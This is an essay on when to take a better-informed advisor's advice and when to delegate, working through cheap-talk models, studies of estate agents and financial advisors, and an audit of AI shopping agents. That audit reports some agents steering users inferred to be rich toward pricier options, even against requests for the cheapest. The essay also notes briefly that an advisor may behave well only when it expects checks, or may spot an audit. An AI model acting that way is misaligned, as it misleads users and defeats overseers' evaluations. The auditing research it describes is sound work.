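# When to take a more capable advisor's advice and when to let it decide

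## Advice, authority and the choice between them

Someone who has to make a decision can often turn to a party that understands the matter better, as a patient turns to a specialist, a minister to civil servants, or a saver to a fund manager. The better-informed party's aims may differ slightly or greatly from the person's. Game theory, decision theory and political philosophy all address how far the person should then listen and whether to let the other party decide. Economists call the person who initially holds the decision the principal or the receiver, and the better-informed party the agent, the expert or the sender. Here, "person" and "advisor" cover all of these terms.

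A saver with a lump sum must decide what fraction of it to put into the stock market. She can choose from four arrangements.

- She decides alone. A firm buys and sells what she tells it to and recommends nothing.
- She takes advice. The firm recommends a fraction, and she then picks whatever fraction she likes.
- She delegates within limits. The firm picks the fraction, but only inside bounds that she has set beforehand, for instance never more than 60%.
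- She delegates fully. The firm picks any fraction it thinks fit, and its trades go through without her agreement.

Financial firms already offer most of these arrangements under standard names. Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC, tells savers that under an "execution-only" service they get no recommendations, that under an "advisory" service they "retain full control", and that under a "discretionary" service they give the provider "full permission" to trade for them. Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, makes the same three-way division in *Types of Investment Services*. Neither authority separates limited from unlimited discretion, though the difference can matter a good deal to the saver. Even a discretionary manager needs information from the saver, who knows less about markets but more about what she wants the money for. The CCPC says the firm assesses her goals and her attitude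 to risk before it starts making decisions.

Formal models of authority within limits go back at least to Herbert Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). Simon compared a sales contract, which fixes in advance what one side will deliver, with an employment contract, which lets the employer decide later what work the worker will do. He asked when it is rational to prefer the employment contract, and what limits on the employer's authority would then be rational. The worker corresponds to the saver, because the worker is the one who gives up some choices.

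### What separates advice from authority

Advice is a recommendation or report that the person is free to ignore. Authority is the right to make the choice, so the advisor's decision takes effect without the person's agreement. Delegating means giving the advisor authority, fully or within limits. The practical test is what happens when the person does nothing. If a saver doesn't respond when her investment manager recommends moving her money, the money stays where it is unless she has given the manager authority to move it.

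Regulators punish brokers who make decisions their clients have not authorised. According to FINRA's *Discretionary Trading*, a guide for investors from the body that oversees American brokers, a broker may trade at its own discretion only if the client has authorised this in writing and the broker's firm has approved. FINRA fined and suspended a representative in Florida over 14 trades in three customers' accounts. He had discussed his general strategy with the customers but had not asked them to approve the trades, and a client who agrees with a strategy does not thereby authorise the broker to carry it out.

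The classic statement of the distinction is in chapter 25 of *Leviathan*, by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. He observed that counsel and command are easy to confuse because both use the imperative. A doctor and a general can each say "do this". Someone giving a command offers no reason except his own will, while someone giving counsel argues from the benefit to the listener. Hobbes concluded that a man can be bound to obey a command, for instance because he has covenanted to obey, but cannot be bound to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on himself. If he does covenant to follow it, the counsel becomes a command. So a saver who promises to do whatever her advisor recommends has handed over authority, even if the contract calls the service advice.

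It is better to treat who decides and who is meant to benefit as separate questions. Hobbes linked them, holding that whoever commands is after his own benefit, while counsel at least professes to aim at the listener's. But a fund manager with full discretion has authority and is supposed to use it for the client, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz later built an account of legitimate authority around that kind of case. Advice can also serve the advisor, as Hobbes recognized. He called such advice exhortation, "counsel vehemently pressed", and took long and heated urging as evidence that the speaker had a stake in the outcome. He thought such a counsellor was corrupt even when the advice was good, just as a judge who takes money for a just sentence is unjust.

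Advice can also become authority in practice without any promise. In *The Economics of Advice*, the economist Marco Ottaviani (2000) studied financial advisors with some "naive" clients, who follow every recommendation. He treated a naive client as equivalent to one who has delegated the decision. Such a client still has what economists call formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but the advisor has real authority, effective control over what happens.

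### Three ways of being more capable

"Knows better" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

The advisor may know facts that the person does not. In Hobbes's example, a counsellor advising on dealings with another state must have seen the intelligence reports and letters from that state and the records of past treaties, which only those the sovereign admits can see. An outsider's wisdom cannot make up for not having seen them. This kind of gap is in principle the easiest to close, because an honest advisor can share the facts, and the person can then use them as well as the advisor can.

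Or the advisor may have the same facts as the person it advises but reason better from them. A patient and a radiologist can look at the same scan, and only the radiologist sees the tumour. Hobbes thought the source of such ability depends on the subject. Where there are "infallible rules", as geometry provides for building engines and edifices, someone who has learned the rule gives better counsel than any amount of experience can. Where there are no such rules, the best judge is whoever has the most experience of that kind of business. Talking does less to close this gap, because the radiologist can report the conclusion and point at the shadow on the film, but the patient still won't be able to read the next scan. An advisor who relies on a rule can at least set out the steps for someone else to follow, while one who relies on long experience may not be able to.

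Finally, the advisor may have greater reach, meaning more options. A surgeon can perform an operation that the patient cannot, and a large fund can buy assets sold only in lots that far exceed a household's savings. Even perfect advice about an option does not help a person who has no way to take it. She may still be able to make the decision and hand over only the execution, as a patient does when she consents to a specific operation. That works when there are few choices and time to make them. Otherwise, handing over the execution tends to mean handing over the decision too. A fund manager who makes forty trades a day cannot consult the client on each one, and a surgeon who finds something unexpected during an operation cannot wake the patient to ask.

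Most real advisors are ahead in all of these respects at once, by different amounts.

### Three ways of wanting something different

Hobbes's first condition for a good counsellor was that his aims and interests not conflict with those of the person he advises. He reasoned by comparing counsellors to memory. When a man consults his own experience, it has no passions or interests of its own. Counsellors serve as the state's memory, but they have private ends, which make their counsel "always suspected". Hobbes's condition does not require identical ends, and much of the economics of advice concerns cases where the ends are neither identical nor directly opposed.

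The mildest departure is a steady bias that the person knows about. Bias, written *b*, is the distance between the choice the advisor wants and the choice best for the person in the same circumstances. Ottaviani traced it to commissions. His advisor has a professional motive to give good advice, which brings repeat custom and favourable publicity, and a partisan motive, because the firms whose products he recommends pay him a percentage of what the client invests. If the best amount for the client is *x* and the client invests *a*, the advisor wants to maximise −(*a* − *x*)² + *ka*, where the first term represents the professional motive and the second the commission, paid at rate *k*. Setting the derivative −2(*a* − *x*) + *k* to zero gives *a* = *x* + *k*/2. The bias is therefore *k*/2 however much the client ought to invest, and a client who knows the commission rate can work it out.

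Often the client does not know the advisor's bias. She may be unsure whether there is any, or which way it runs. One advisor may earn more when clients buy shares and another when they buy bonds, and she cannot tell which is which. Ottaviani considered an advisor who is equally likely to want *b* too much or *b* too little. The average bias is zero, but every such advisor is off by *b*. The client cannot correct for this by lowering every recommendation by *b*, because half the time that would double the error.

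A biased advisor still wants the choice to follow the facts, with a constant added, whereas an enemy gains from the person's error itself. In his lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2007), the economist Joel Sobel lists some common interest among the necessary conditions for meaningful costless communication, and adds that "naively" this rules out communication with enemies. If a message led the person towards the right choice, an enemy would send a different one. If she made a habit of doing the opposite of what the enemy recommended, the enemy would start recommending the right choice. She therefore has no stable way to interpret the messages and learns nothing from them.

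### A model with one number in it

The four arrangements are easier to compare in a case simple enough to compute. The standard one comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), which analyses a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action determines the welfare of both. In its simplest version, the best choice for the person is a number *x* between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of her savings that the saver ought to put into shares if she knew everything relevant. The advisor sees *x*, while the person does not and considers every value equally likely. Somebody then makes a choice *a*.

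The person loses (*a* − *x*)², the squared distance between the choice made and the best one. Squaring makes large errors disproportionately bad: missing by 0.4 costs four times as much as missing by 0.2. The advisor loses (*a* − *x* − *b*)², so it would like the choice to be higher than *x* by *b*. If *x* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.1, the advisor's favourite choice is 0.5, which would cost the saver 0.01. (When *x* is close to 1 the advisor's favourite can exceed 1, which for a saver would mean investing borrowed money. The model allows this.)

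Under the advice arrangement, the advisor sends a message and the person then chooses. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it binds nobody, nobody can verify it, and it affects either side's loss only through the person's choice. The model therefore differs from settings where people prove things by paying for them. *Giving and Receiving Advice* (Sobel, 2013) describes one such setting, in which workers may invest in otherwise useless education to convince an employer.

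Deciding alone is the benchmark. The saver picks some *a* without knowing *x*, and her expected loss is the average of (*a* − *x*)² over all values of *x* from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ (*a* − *x*)² d*x* = *a*² − *a* + 1/3 = (*a* − 1/2)² + 1/12.

The squared term is zero at *a* = 1/2, so her best choice is the midpoint, which gives an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. She loses nothing if the truth is 0.5 and 0.25 if it is 0 or 1. If she picked 0 instead, her expected loss would be 1/3. She would lose nothing if she could see *x* herself, so the advisor's knowledge can reduce her expected loss by at most 1/12. An arrangement that leaves her with an expected loss above 1/12 is worse for her than having no advisor.

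The advisor also does badly when she decides alone, with an expected loss of 1/12 + *b*². Her ignorance of *x* adds 1/12 to each of their losses, and their disagreement adds *b*² to the advisor's. In this model, then, both want the decision to reflect *x*, but they disagree about what the decision should be for any given *x*.

The model leaves out a lot. It covers a single decision and none that follow. Both parties have the same options, so it can't represent an advisor who is able to do things the person can't. A constant *b* describes a steady bias, not hostility. The model handles superior reasoning better than one might expect, because *x* can stand for the conclusion of an argument the person can't follow as well as for a fact she hasn't heard.

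### Why the choice is hard

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares the two central alternatives, delegating a decision and keeping it while taking advice. A person who delegates gets a decision that uses everything the advisor knows but also reflects the advisor's bias. If she keeps the decision and listens to the advisor, she can refuse a bad recommendation, but she learns only what the advisor chooses to tell her. If she decides without consulting the advisor, she avoids the bias but loses the advisor's knowledge.

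Choosing among these is hard because the advisor is most useful where she knows least, which is also where she is least able to check its advice. In the model, suppose that *b* is 0.1 and the advisor recommends 0.6. An advisor that saw 0.6 and reported it honestly would recommend this, and so would one that saw 0.5 and added its bias. To tell the two apart, she would have to know *x* already, and then she would not need to ask. This is less of a problem when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. The saver's answer, however, is hard to check. If her shares fall by a fifth over the following year, she still cannot tell whether the recommendation was biased, mistaken or just unlucky.

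## Estimating how much more the advisor knows and how far its goals differ

In the model above, the person knew that the advisor saw *x*, the best choice for her, and she knew its bias *b*. A real saver knows neither, so she has to estimate how much closer to *x* the advisor can get than she would alone, and how far its own goals would then move the choice away from *x*.

The results of past advice reflect both how much the advisor knows and how far its goals differ, without separating the two. Suppose the advisor no longer sees *x* exactly, and its belief about *x* is off by an average error *e*. If it recommends the choice it wants, it recommends *x* + *e* + *b*. Take a saver who ought to hold half her money in shares and whose advisor recommends 0.7. A commission could explain the whole gap (*b* = 0.2, *e* = 0), or the advisor could sincerely overrate shares (*b* = 0, *e* = 0.2). She loses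 0.04 either way, but abolishing the commission would lower the first advisor's recommendation to 0.5 and leave the second's at 0.7. If *b* = 0.2 and *e* = −0.2, the two cancel and the advisor correctly recommends 0.5, but abolishing the commission would lower its recommendation to 0.3.

### Comparing what advisors do for themselves

An advisor who makes the same kind of choice for himself as for his client relies on the same beliefs both times, but he has no reason to mislead himself. If the best choice is *x* and his beliefs lead him to miss it by *e*, he picks *x* + *e* for himself and recommends *x* + *e* + *b* to the client, where *b* is the bias in his advice. Subtracting his own choice from his recommendation gives *b*, even if nobody knows *x*.

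*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compares estate agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes. Levitt and Syverson expected agents to talk clients into selling too cheaply and too quickly. Agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controls for the houses' observable features. The way agents are paid might explain the difference. Suppose an agent keeps 1.5% of the sale price and could sell a $300,000 house for 3.7% more, or $11,100, by working another week and a half. He would collect about $167 of that increase on a client's house and nearly all of it on his own.

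Since the agent knows the market equally well in both cases, ignorance cannot easily explain the difference, so differing goals are a more likely explanation. The extra days on the market support this, because holding out for a better offer would lead to both a higher price and a longer wait, whereas simply owning nicer houses would raise the price but not obviously lengthen the wait. Still, agents' houses may be better, or harder to value, in ways the data do not record. Some clients also need to move by a certain date, and for them a quick sale is the right choice and not a sign of bias. The 3.7% is therefore a rough estimate of how far agents' goals diverge from those of an average client, and is of little use for judging any particular agent.

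The same comparison gave a different result for financial advisors. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) uses records from two Canadian mutual fund dealers, covering 488,263 clients between 1999 and 2013 and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisors. These advisors could recommend any mutual fund but could not trade for clients on their own authority, so this was advice rather than delegation. They earned commissions on what they sold, and Canadian law did not require them to put clients' interests first.

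The advisors bought funds for themselves that were about as expensive as the ones they sold to clients. If commissions had driven the advice, they should have kept cheap index funds for themselves. The advisors' own funds charged an average of 2.43% a year, against 2.36% for clients' funds. Advisors held 1.2% of their money in index funds, and clients 1.5%. The advisors also traded more often than their clients and had a slightly stronger preference for funds that had just done well. After all fees, and after crediting advisors with the commissions on their own purchases, both groups fell about 3% a year short of benchmarks with similar risk.

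In the notation above, *b* was close to zero on average and *e* was not. Showing that *e* was not close to zero required the benchmarks, because comparing advisors with their clients cancels out any errors they share. That comparison alone would have given the same result if everyone had been investing very well.

The advisors studied by Linnainmaa and colleagues did not seem to be holding bad funds in their own portfolios just to make clients trust their recommendations. More than 400 of them stopped advising, and nearly 90% of those kept a portfolio at their old firm. Although they no longer had clients to impress, they kept buying actively managed funds that had recently done well, and the cost of those funds relative to others in the same asset class hardly changed. Holding bad funds to win trust also costs an advisor more when his own portfolio is large relative to his clients'. If that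 were the motive, advisors with relatively large portfolios should have invested less like their clients, but they invested more like them. Advisors would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying their clients' portfolios exactly, and an advisor trying to win trust has no reason to buy even worse funds than the ones he is trying to sell.

This is good evidence that the typical advisor in these firms believed what he said. Some recommendations may still have been self-serving, since about three-quarters of client purchases were of funds that the advisor neither bought nor held at the time. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero put more weight on this possibility in an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015). They wrote that conflicts of interest matter and that advisors sometimes make trades that benefit only themselves, even though most invest like their clients.

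The conflict may also lie with the firm that hires the advisor. A firm that profits from expensive funds could hire people who sincerely believe in them, and its clients would then get biased advice from honest advisors. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, because the advisors were franchisees whom the firms did not screen beyond checking their licences, but it could matter a great deal elsewhere. A client who is satisfied that an advisor is sincere knows something about the advisor's goals, but she still has to ask who chose this advisor and why.

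Experts' own choices can also reveal what they know. Linnainmaa and colleagues cite research in which pharmacists and chefs tended to buy cheaper store brands instead of national ones. A shopper who learns this benefits from the pharmacist's knowledge without asking for advice, and the pharmacist had no motive to mislead anyone when shopping for himself.

### Changing the incentive or the client

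Many advisors never face the client's choice themselves, and those who do usually keep their portfolios private, so it is often impossible to compare their advice with what they choose for themselves. The alternative is to vary one thing about the situation and see whether the advice changes.

The cleanest test is to change the advisor's pay. If the commission rate changed but the advisor's beliefs did not, the change in its recommendations would show how much pay had influenced them. Australia legislated against commissions in 2012, and Britain's regulator banned them in 2013. America's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2015 that ending conflicted advice would add one percentage point a year to returns on retirement accounts. Linnainmaa and colleagues expect bans to achieve less than policymakers hope, because an advisor who believes in expensive funds will keep recommending them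 without a commission.

A client usually can't change how her advisor is paid, but she can change the portfolio she shows him. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors to financial advisors, posing as clients with different portfolios. Some portfolios chased recent returns, which serves advisors' financial interest. Others held a single company's stock or index funds with very low fees, which goes against it. The advisors failed to correct the clients' mistakes and often reinforced the ones that made the advisors money. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees on clients who had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

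The last result is the most informative, because an advisor with sound beliefs and no stake in the matter would have told such a client to leave her money where it was. But either fees or a sincere belief that active managers beat the market would produce this pattern. Linnainmaa and colleagues use their own findings to explain this result, arguing that because advisors chase returns themselves, they don't talk clients out of it. An audit that varies the client's portfolio shows which way the advice leans, but either *b* or *e* can make it lean that way.

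Researchers can repeat an audit many thousands of times when the advisor is software. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, meaning language models that search a catalogue for a user and recommend what to buy. They ran 325,000 trials on 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen families. Each agent chose from 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes in computer science, and recommended five.

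The researchers invented 32 users, all named Alex. Each had one of two settings for finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, and every combination appeared once. Sixteen users were therefore rich and sixteen poor, with the other traits balanced between the groups. The requests gave no hint of wealth, and the catalogue and prices never changed. The researchers measured the average price of the five recommendations, and defined the "gap" as the average for rich users minus the average for poor ones.

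| Model | Flight gap | Flight gap with financial details blocked | Insurance gap, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $4 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $17 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | −$11 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | −$1 | $122 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | $14 | $6 | $17 |

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to richer users in every domain where the researchers had enough valid trials. The agents recommended flights that cost $85 more to rich users and $51 less to poor users than the flights they recommended to a user they knew nothing about. Blocking the user's financial details nearly closed the gap, while blocking employment, health, life events or neighbourhood left most of it in place. The researchers changed one attribute at a time, so they could tell which one affected the advice.

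The agents could also infer wealth on their own. In some trials they had no profile, only an inbox of ten emails, including a tax notice that mentioned either $847,000 of capital gains or $31,400 of wages. When they could read only the subject lines, which were identical for rich and poor, no model showed a significant gap. After opening two emails, Claude Opus 4.8 had a flight gap of $248.

Nobody paid the agents a commission in this experiment, so the price gap is not the kind of bias Ottaviani described. Priyanshu and colleagues do not assume that the agents have intentions, and they point out that a price gap does not by itself show harm, because rich travellers may well prefer better seats. To control for this, they had some users ask for the cheapest flight. For those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to rich users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The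 gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were $21 and $20. (The paper's discussion section treats the $208 as the excess over the cheapest fare, but it is the difference between the two groups.)

The gap for Claude Opus 4.8 was the largest overall, but it almost disappeared once the user asked for the cheapest flight, so it looks more like a guess about rich people's tastes than a competing goal. The same request did not have this effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may take "cheapest" to mean cheap relative to what this user can afford. If so, even that model misunderstood the request. Replacing "cheapest" with "under $200" brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

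Telling the advisor something and seeing whether it adjusts is a reasonable way to test for a mistaken belief, because a plain correction should fix a mistake. The test isn't decisive, because a belief can be as hard to change as a motive. The Canadian advisors kept believing in active management through years of poor returns on their own savings. The AI study is also limited because it used synthetic users, single-request trials and only two levels of wealth, which probably made the signal clearer than it would be in a real inbox.

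### Scoring the record

To estimate how much the advisor knows, the person needs a record of its forecasts or decisions and of what happened afterwards. The two comparisons so far give little information about this.

Forecasts are easier to score than decisions. An advisor is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so that 80% of the events it calls 80% likely happen. Suppose three estate agents each estimate the probability that each of 100 houses will sell within two months. Of the 40 attractive houses, 32 sell, and of the 60 less attractive ones, 18 sell. Each agent's Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a sale as 1 and no sale as 0, so a lower score is better.

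| | Forecast for the 40 attractive houses | Forecast for the other 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 30% | 0.190 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| Carla | 95% | 15% | 0.213 |

Anna is calibrated, and so is Ben, because exactly half of the 100 houses sold. But Ben can't tell which houses are more likely to sell, so calibration alone isn't evidence of useful knowledge. Carla is badly calibrated because she overstates her confidence, but she still scores better than Ben because she sorts the houses as well as Anna does. A client who has seen enough of Carla's record can read her 95% as 80% and her 15% as 30%, which makes her forecasts as useful as Anna's.

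To estimate the knowledge gap from scores, the client has to forecast the same houses herself and write down her forecasts before she hears anyone else's. If she scores 0.25, Anna's knowledge is worth 0.06 to her on this scale.

An advisor's forecasting record is weaker evidence of its motives than of its knowledge. An agent who overstates every chance of success may be an optimist, or may want the client to sign a contract. Comparing forecasts by what the advisor stood to gain can help distinguish these explanations. If its forecasts are accurate where it has no stake and inflated where it earns a fee, the fee is a likelier explanation than general optimism, though the two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

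Scoring also takes a lot of data. If Anna is calibrated and gives each of 40 houses an 80% chance of selling, the number that sell will still vary by chance from about 27 to 37. It takes roughly 250 forecasts of 80% to distinguish a calibrated advisor from one whose 80% forecasts come true 75% of the time.

Decisions are even harder to judge, because luck plays a larger part and the options that the person rejected leave no record. In the simplest of three models, the Canadian clients beat their benchmark by an estimated 0.14% a year before fees, with a statistical uncertainty of about two percentage points in either direction. The uncertainty was that large even with 14 years of data on nearly half a million clients, because they were all exposed to the same market swings. A single client judging a single advisor on five years of returns is mostly measuring luck. Linnainmaa and colleagues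 could measure the difference between advisors and clients much more precisely, because the market swings affected both and canceled out.

Large samples can still reveal differences in skill. Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham (2020) studied 10.4 million property listings and found that houses listed by inexperienced agents were less likely to sell, and that the gap was largest during the housing bust. Commission rates were fixed, so differences in pay probably don't explain this, and skill is the natural explanation. I would not treat the sale rate as a pure measure of skill, though, because an agent can also sell more houses by talking clients into accepting low offers, as Levitt and Syverson worried.

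All of this assumes that the outcome eventually becomes known. If a surgeon says an operation is necessary and the patient has it and recovers, nobody finds out whether she would have recovered without it. It may take thirty years to learn whether advice about a pension was good. Without an outcome, the advisor's forecast can't be scored for accuracy. The person being advised could compare it with her own opinion or a second expert's, but the score would then measure agreement, and an advisor who knew more than both of them would lose marks for disagreeing when it was right.

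The usual way around this is to score the advisor on questions that get answered and assume it does as well on the rest. For example, trials of an operation on many patients can show how often it helps, even though no single patient learns what would have happened to her without it. The assumption fails if the unanswered questions are harder or of a different type. It also fails if the advisor behaves well only where it expects someone to check, in order to gain trust.

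### When the advisor is far ahead

These methods differ in how well they work as the gap in ability between the advisor and the person grows. Comparing what advisors do for themselves with what they do for clients requires little expertise. She can see that an agent held out longer when selling his own house than a client's without knowing what either house was worth. But the method needs an advisor whose situation resembles hers, and the more an advisor's abilities and reach exceed her own, the less she can learn from its choices about what she should do. A billionaire's portfolio is a poor guide for someone who may need her savings next year, and the shopping agents in the AI study had no flights of their own to book. Even when the comparison works, it detects only differences in goals, so it misses any mistake that a brilliant advisor makes both for itself and for its clients.

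Changing the situation and watching the advice also works when the person doesn't know the right answer, as long as she can tell that the change shouldn't matter. That was easy with "find the cheapest", since anyone can compare two prices, but it is much harder when the advice is about surgery or a merger. If an advisor gives two similar patients different recommendations, the reason could be a hidden motive or a detail that only an expert would notice. She also has to think of the right thing to vary, because an advisor that doesn't respond to wealth may still respond to age. A sufficiently perceptive advisor may also recognise that it is being audited.

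A record of forecasts is the most reliable measure of an advisor's knowledge, because the person can check forecasts against outcomes without being an expert. Someone who knows no meteorology can still establish that a weather forecaster is excellent. If the person asks only questions she can already answer, a slightly better advisor and a vastly better one will both get full marks, and she will learn only the minimum size of the gap. She needs many questions that nobody can answer yet but everybody will be able to answer soon, such as whether it will rain tomorrow or how next month's house sale will turn out. A decision she will make only once in her life usually doesn't provide such questions.

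## Comparing advice with full delegation

Suppose the saver has concluded from her estimates that the advisor can see *x* and would like her to invest *b* more than that. In the standard model, whenever the advice is worth hearing, she does better to let the advisor choose than to take advice and decide herself, even though she could ignore the advice. The reason lies in what happens to advice when both sides know about the bias.

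### Why she cannot believe an exact report

Suppose *b* = 0.1 and she does whatever the advisor reports. An advisor that sees 0.4 will then report 0.5, the action it prefers. She knows about the bias, so she starts subtracting 0.1 from every report. The advisor then reports 0.6, she subtracts 0.2, and so on without end.

Ottaviani gives a short proof that no exact code can be stable. Under such a code, she could work out *x* from every message and would always choose exactly *x*. An advisor that saw 0 would then get a choice of 0, which is *b* away from the choice it prefers. If it instead sent the message for *x* = *b*, she would choose *b*, its preferred choice. The advisor would therefore abandon the code, and she would have no reason to keep trusting it.

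An advisor can still be truthful when its messages are vague. Suppose it only ever says "low", which she takes to mean anything below 0.3, or "high", which she takes to mean anything above. She picks the middle of the range she hears, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". An advisor that sees 0.2 would like her to choose 0.3. It can't exaggerate slightly, because the only other message moves her to 0.65. Saying "high" would put her choice 0.35 above the one it wants, while saying "low" puts it only 0.15 below, so it truthfully says "low".

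Game theorists call this an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions every equilibrium of this game has the same form. The advisor in effect reports only which of several intervals *x* lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found some incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

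Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes, why no finer messages can work. For any two choices she might make in response to different messages, the advisor's preference for the higher one grows with *x*, so there is one cut-off value of *x* at which it is indifferent. It steers her to the lower choice below the cut-off and to the higher one above it, so the messages sort the possible values into intervals. In the saver's case, the advisor's favourite choice at the cut-off is the cut-off plus *b*, which lies midway between the two choices. The lower choice is an average of values below the cut-off, so it cannot exceed the cut-off. The midpoint is therefore at least *b* above the lower choice, and the two choices are at least 2*b* apart. With *b* = 0.1 they are at least 0.2 apart, which leaves room for only a handful of choices.

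### Where the boundaries fall

A boundary at 0.5 would tell her more than the one at 0.3, but the advisor would not always report truthfully. With a boundary at 0.5, she would choose 0.25 after hearing "low" and 0.75 after hearing "high". An advisor that saw 0.45 would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would say "high" even though the truth was below 0.5. She would realise this and stop taking "high" to mean "above 0.5".

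A boundary holds only if an advisor that sees exactly the boundary value doesn't care which message it sends. Call the boundary *c*, and let the interval below it have width *w* and the interval above it width *v*. She picks the midpoints, *c* − *w*/2 and *c* + *v*/2. The point midway between those two choices is

*c* + (*v* − *w*)/4.

The advisor at the boundary wants *c* + *b*, so it is indifferent only if *c* + *b* is the midway point. That requires (*v* − *w*)/4 = *b*, or *v* = *w* + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* wider than the one below it. Because the advisor always wants her to go higher, its claims that *x* is high are less believable, and they cover wider intervals.

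This also settles how many messages there can be. If the lowest interval has width *w* and there are *N* intervals, the widths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on, and they add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*. The total has to be 1 and *w* has to be positive, so *N* distinct messages are possible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Two messages are possible only if the bias *b* is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and ten only if it is below 1/180. When *b* = 0.1, the limit is two messages. They cover intervals of width *w* and *w* + 0.4, which must add up to 1, so *w* = 0.3 and the boundary between them is at 0.3.

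Her expected loss comes from adding up the intervals. The truth falls in an interval of width *w* with probability *w*. When it does, the average squared distance from the midpoint is *w*²/12, by the same calculation that gave 1/12 for deciding alone. So each interval contributes *w*³/12, and with the widths above the sum comes to

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

For *b* = 0.1 and *N* = 2, this is 0.0208 + 0.01, or about 0.031. Her loss is 0.083 if she decides alone, so even an advisor that can only say "low" or "high" removes well over half of it.

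The two sides may not communicate this well. There is always also a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the advisor says anything it likes and she ignores it. Wolitzky points out that both sides prefer the more informative equilibria in this model, because the advisor's expected loss is always hers plus *b*². He also reports an argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel for expecting the most informative one. An advisor with an upward bias could credibly admit that *x* is 0, since it would have little reason to say so otherwise. If she were ignoring it and choosing 0.5, an advisor that saw 0 and wanted 0.1 would gain by admitting this, so babbling would break down. With the two messages above, that advisor already gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so it would not gain by admitting that *x* is 0. The comparisons below use the most informative equilibrium, which shows advice at its best.

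### What she loses by delegating

If she hands over the decision completely, the advisor picks *x* + *b* every time and she loses *b*². With *b* = 0.1, her loss is 0.01, about a third of what she loses by taking advice.

The same ranking holds for every bias small enough for advice to carry information. If there are at least two messages, (*N*² − 1)/3 is at least 1, so the second term in the loss from advice is at least *b*², the loss from full delegation, and the first term adds to the loss from advice.

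Once *b* reaches 1/4, she can no longer believe anything the advisor tells her, so taking its advice is the same as deciding alone, which gives a loss of 1/12. Delegating gives a loss of *b*², which is smaller until *b* reaches 1/√12, or about 0.289. For biases between 0.25 and 0.289, she should therefore let the advisor decide even though she can't believe its advice.

| Bias *b* | Distinct messages | Loss from taking advice | Loss from full delegation | Loss from deciding alone |
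|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.083 |

The advantage of delegating grows, in proportion, as the two sides' goals get closer. For small biases the loss from advice is roughly *b*/3, while the loss from delegation is *b*². At *b* = 0.01 the advisor can send seven different messages, and she still loses 33 times as much by listening as by delegating. (Ottaviani's draft prints the first term of the loss as 1/(12*N*), and as a result it has the loss from advice shrinking with the square root of *b*. Adding up the intervals directly shows that the term should be 1/(12*N*²). The ranking is the same either way.)

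When she takes advice, her choices are right on average because she allows for the advisor's bias in interpreting every message. The advisor gains nothing from its bias, but the bias still destroys information because it forces the messages to be vague. When she delegates, the advisor uses all its information, but every choice is too high by *b*. A small constant error does less harm than occasional large ones, such as choosing 0.65 when *x* is 0.99 in the two-message case.

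The advisor prefers delegation too. With *b* = 0.1, it loses 0.041 when she listens to its advice and decides, and nothing when it decides. Ottaviani also reports that Dessein established the result for other preferences and other distributions of *x*, as long as the bias is small enough.

In this model, she gains from delegating because she can no longer change the advisor's decision. If the advisor chose 0.5 and she could still change it, she would infer that *x* was 0.4 and change it to 0.4. The advisor would anticipate this and choose a higher number, so its choice would just be advice for her to discount. Resolving to follow every recommendation wouldn't give her the same benefit, because each time she would be tempted to subtract *b*.

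### How much bias she can put up with

Suppose *x* can lie anywhere in a range of width *L*, instead of between 0 and 1. Dividing all distances by *L* gives the earlier problem with a bias of *b*/*L*. The squared losses are all *L*² times as large as in that problem, so the same choice is best. Advice therefore carries information if *b* is below *L*/4, and delegating beats deciding alone if *b* is below 0.289*L*. If she is twice as uncertain, she can tolerate twice the bias. Dessein's general conclusion also depends on the size of the conflict relative to the person's uncertainty.

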